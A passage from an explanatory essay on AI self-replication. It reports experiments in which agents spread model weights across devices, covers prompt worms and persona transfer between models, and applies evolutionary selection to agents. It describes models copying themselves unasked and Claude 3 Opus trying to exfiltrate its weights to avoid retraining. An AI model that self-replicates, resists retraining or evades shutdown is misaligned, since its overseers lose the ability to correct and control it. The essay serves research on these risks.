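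The main test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, put a working model on all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue. They expect the number of copies of such a program to take days to double. At three days per doubling, it would spread from one device to a million in about two months. The Mirai botnet doubled roughly every 75 minutes in its first 20 hours, assuming it started from one device.

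Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, his reasons were that Anthropic's own software launched the AI programs, the prompt told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Another criticism, in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), is that the model in control ran elsewhere. The model that GLM-5.2 installed was also much smaller, with 8 billion weights.

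These last two points matter most for evolution. If a large model does the work and a small one receives the copies, the small one may be unable to continue once the large one is gone. The missing passwords are a less serious gap, since Palisade's agents and Guan's worm broke into their targets. But none of these experiments showed a small model completing the whole cycle on household devices, and the forecast that one soon will is an extrapolation from a trend.

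Outside experts also doubted that Palisade's result would matter much in practice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the largest models need too many resources to copy themselves this way, and that he worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention.

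Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes and takes 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or more than a day on a slow home connection. Air and colleagues respond to doubts about size by saying that such transfers are routine where people run AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intrusion. The doubts are strongest for the largest models and weaker for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip.

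### Copying without an order

In all of these 2026 experiments, people told the agents to spread or built them to do so, so the results measure the agents' ability to spread. The Fudan researchers also reported cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster.

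Another experiment suggests why a model might try to copy itself. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to Air and colleagues, the model then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. A stable drive to reproduce should also have appeared in the control condition, where the model had no retraining to avoid, so the difference fits instrumental convergence better.

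The UK AI Security Institute's measure of models' ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no model try to do so unasked in its tests. It could have missed a tendency that appears only in situations it did not test.

### Agents stored as text

An agent may be able to copy itself without moving any weights. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs AI agents, and its agents differ from one another only in about 50 kilobytes of text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses its title as the name for agents that copy these files to another server and start a new agent from them. The OpenClaw software is public, and the new agent can use a language model over the internet, as the original did. Copying the text files takes 0.04 seconds on the same slow connection that takes a day to copy Qwen's weights.

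The files work because OpenClaw inserts some of them into the model's prompt whenever the agent acts. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that those files contain instructions to read others, such as the agent's memory and daily logs. The program also runs the agent about every half hour, so the agent can act without waiting for a user.

Copies would inherit their parent's text exactly, and variation would arise whenever an agent edited its files or added to its memory. For example, an agent might record which hosting company has the lowest prices, and its copies would start with that note and save money. If agents with the note leave an average of 1.3 copies a week and agents without it leave 1.1, the ratio of agents with the note to agents without it grows about 28-fold in 20 weeks. A line of text that made an agent more inclined to copy itself would spread in the same way. *Personality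 Self-Replicators* therefore predicts that both the ability and the tendency to spread would increase.

Text is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour, because different models can respond to the same text differently. An agent that switches to a cheaper model may lose the habits that helped it spread, even if it keeps its files. An edit could also remove the instruction to copy, which would end that line of descent.

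Someone also has to pay for these agents' servers and for each use of the model, unless the agent finds free services or earns money. The essay mentions that agents have tried to fund themselves through prediction markets, small jobs and new cryptocurrencies, and that many of these attempts failed. It describes no population of agents that supports itself this way. The essay describes Moltbunker, a project that promised to host agents outside human control, as probably a scam.

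A hosting company can stop such an agent by shutting down its server, a model provider by refusing its requests, and a payment company by cutting off its money. All of these are harder if the agent uses an open-weight model and spreads itself over many machines. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes it as less serious than the harm from a powerful model copying its weights.

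An even simpler replicator is a prompt worm, text that leads a language model to repeat it in messages to other AI systems. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated one in 2024. Its targets, according to Guan and colleagues, were AI email assistants. A prompt worm has no character or memory of its own. Like one of Tierra's parasites, it relies on other programs to copy it, and it can spread only where AI systems act on text that strangers send them.

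### Moving a persona into new weights

Nobody in these sources tested whether OpenClaw files can maintain a population. *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, describes a related attempt to move a persona, or character that a model plays, from one model to another through fine-tuning. The experimenters started with a prompt from Reddit for an "awakened" persona that talks about recursion and becoming, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to suit it. They then had the model, playing the persona, describe what a successor should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the description into questions, the persona answered them, and the experimenters fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 50 resulting conversations.

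Each model rated the awakened persona and six alternative identities from −2 to +2. The score is the awakened persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Without the persona's prompt, the original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the fine-tuned parent 0.88 and the offspring 1.38. The same 50 conversations had much less effect on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, raising its score from 0.25 to 0.42.

In a second test, the parent saw pairs of answers and had to pick its own. When the offspring also had the persona's prompt, the parent picked correctly in 29 of 50 pairs, which is close to chance. A modest difference is still possible, because a judge that is right 65% of the time would score 29 or lower in about one such test in five. When the offspring had no prompt, the parent picked correctly in 49 of 50 pairs. The short prompt therefore accounted for much of the offspring's resemblance to its parent. The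 experiment covered only one generation, and the experimenters arranged the fine-tuning.

### Personas that people spread

Some personas had already spread without fine-tuning, because users passed them on. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found similar characters, which she called spiral personas, in many people's chats. Users posted "seeds", prompts that could bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Most of the cases she found began with GPT-4o. There were almost no such cases before January 2025, and CivAI's *Parasitic AI* dates their rapid growth to around the start of April.

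The posts, the prompts and the timing are documented, but the claim that the personas were parasites is an inference. Lopez considers the persona to be the agent and the language model mainly the material it runs on. She thinks most of these personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. But users could also have shared the prompts because they enjoyed the conversations, much as people share songs, and the personas could have spread widely this way without any tendency to expand. Because she searched for personas that had spread, her collection can't show how many never spread beyond a single chat.

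Sources also disagree about how well the personas transfer between models. CivAI reports that the behaviour transfers to most major models, including Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. *Persona self-replication experiment* reports that users who tried to move a particular persona generally failed to reproduce it faithfully. Both reports can be true if the general style transfers more easily than an individual character.

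In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what comparing personas to parasites would predict, while accepting that the comparison is imperfect in important ways. One possible prediction is a trade-off between how fast a persona spreads and how long it keeps its users, like the one that limits virulence in parasites. Suppose a mild persona gains one new user a week through each existing user's posts and keeps users for ten weeks. A more intense one gains three a week but exhausts its users in two. While new users are easy to find, the intense persona grows faster. But once only an eighth of the potential users are left, each user of the mild persona brings in 1.25 new ones in total and each user of the intense one only 0.75, so the mild persona keeps spreading while the intense one declines. To test this, a researcher could collect versions of a seed, count how often people repost each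 one, and check whether later versions keep the wording of the earlier versions that were reposted most.

Users attached to GPT-4o also campaigned to keep it, a campaign that *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* calls the Keep4o movement. OpenAI had trained its models not to support awakened personas and redirected suspicious conversations to a different model. It later removed GPT-4o from the chat interface despite the protests. The movement shows that users will defend a model they like, but since people also protest when a company cancels a television series, it does not show that GPT-4o set out to recruit defenders.

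A developer that gave in to such campaigns would keep the models that inspire the most attachment, and later versions could inherit the traits that inspired it. OpenAI did not give in this time. *Persona self-replication experiment* points out that OpenAI's success depended on its control of the weights, its willingness to train against the personas, and other developers not adopting them.

### How the routes compare

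| | Weights | Agent files | Personas spread by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Exact | Exact text, but behaviour depends on the model | Varies, since users can edit prompts and change models |
| Cost of a copy | Tens of gigabytes or more, and enough computing power | About 50 kilobytes, plus hosting and model use | A post and some of a user's time |
| Human help | None after the first prompt in some tests | Possibly none once the agent has money or free services | A person for each transfer |
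| Ease of shutdown | Hard once copies run on many machines | Easier while the agent depends on a host and a model provider | Easier if one developer controls the model |
| Repeated selection | Observed only in tiny laboratory models | Not observed | Not measured |

Copying weights gives a system the most independence, but exact copies do not vary. Agent files are easy to copy and change, which makes them better suited to evolution, but most depend on companies that can cut them off. Personas spread by users are also easy to copy, but a person can decline to pass them on.

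### Selection over generations

Hintze has observed repeated selection in language models that reproduce, though only in models far too small to hold a conversation. Each one writes out a program that trains its offspring, and errors in the writing are its mutations. In one experiment, 100 models competed under a fixed computing budget. A model that could train left

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

offspring, where B is its budget, C is the cost of its own training, R is the cost of each offspring, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 40 units, a training cost of 15.6 and a cost of 1 per offspring, the ancestor left 24. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and most of the others could not reproduce. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%, and every surviving model carried the same two helpful mutations.

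The outcome depended on how Hintze defined success. In an earlier run, models became parents in proportion to how few resources they used in training. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next. In another experiment, which rewarded copying accurately with few resources, a single lineage cut its resource use per copy more than 20,000-fold. As in the market that charged agents for tokens, selection favoured using fewer resources.

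When the models copied their weights directly, with random changes, they evolved poorly. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The models had to control an agent that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones, and their average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes built up. Twelve others survived because a mutation had switched off further mutation. Their offspring were perfect copies, which kept out new faults but also prevented any improvement. A large model that copied its own weights might also evolve to stop mutating, and so stop improving.

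A larger model could instead train a new model on text it generates, but this is slow and loses knowledge. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models available. After about two days of training on a data-centre chip, the new model recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one powerful consumer graphics card.

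Anthropic's small models did improve over generations when they left notes for later copies. Their success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. Later copies improved by inheriting what earlier copies had learned, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian model. This kind of improvement does not require copies with better notes to leave more descendants.

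For agents stored as text, the closest evidence comes from the arithmetic market, where successful prompts left more descendants, but the researchers' software made every copy. To test what happens when agents copy themselves, an experimenter could place many OpenClaw agents in a closed network with limited computing power and let them copy and edit their own files. If lines of text that encourage copying became more common than in a control where software picks the parents at random, selection would have strengthened the tendency to spread.
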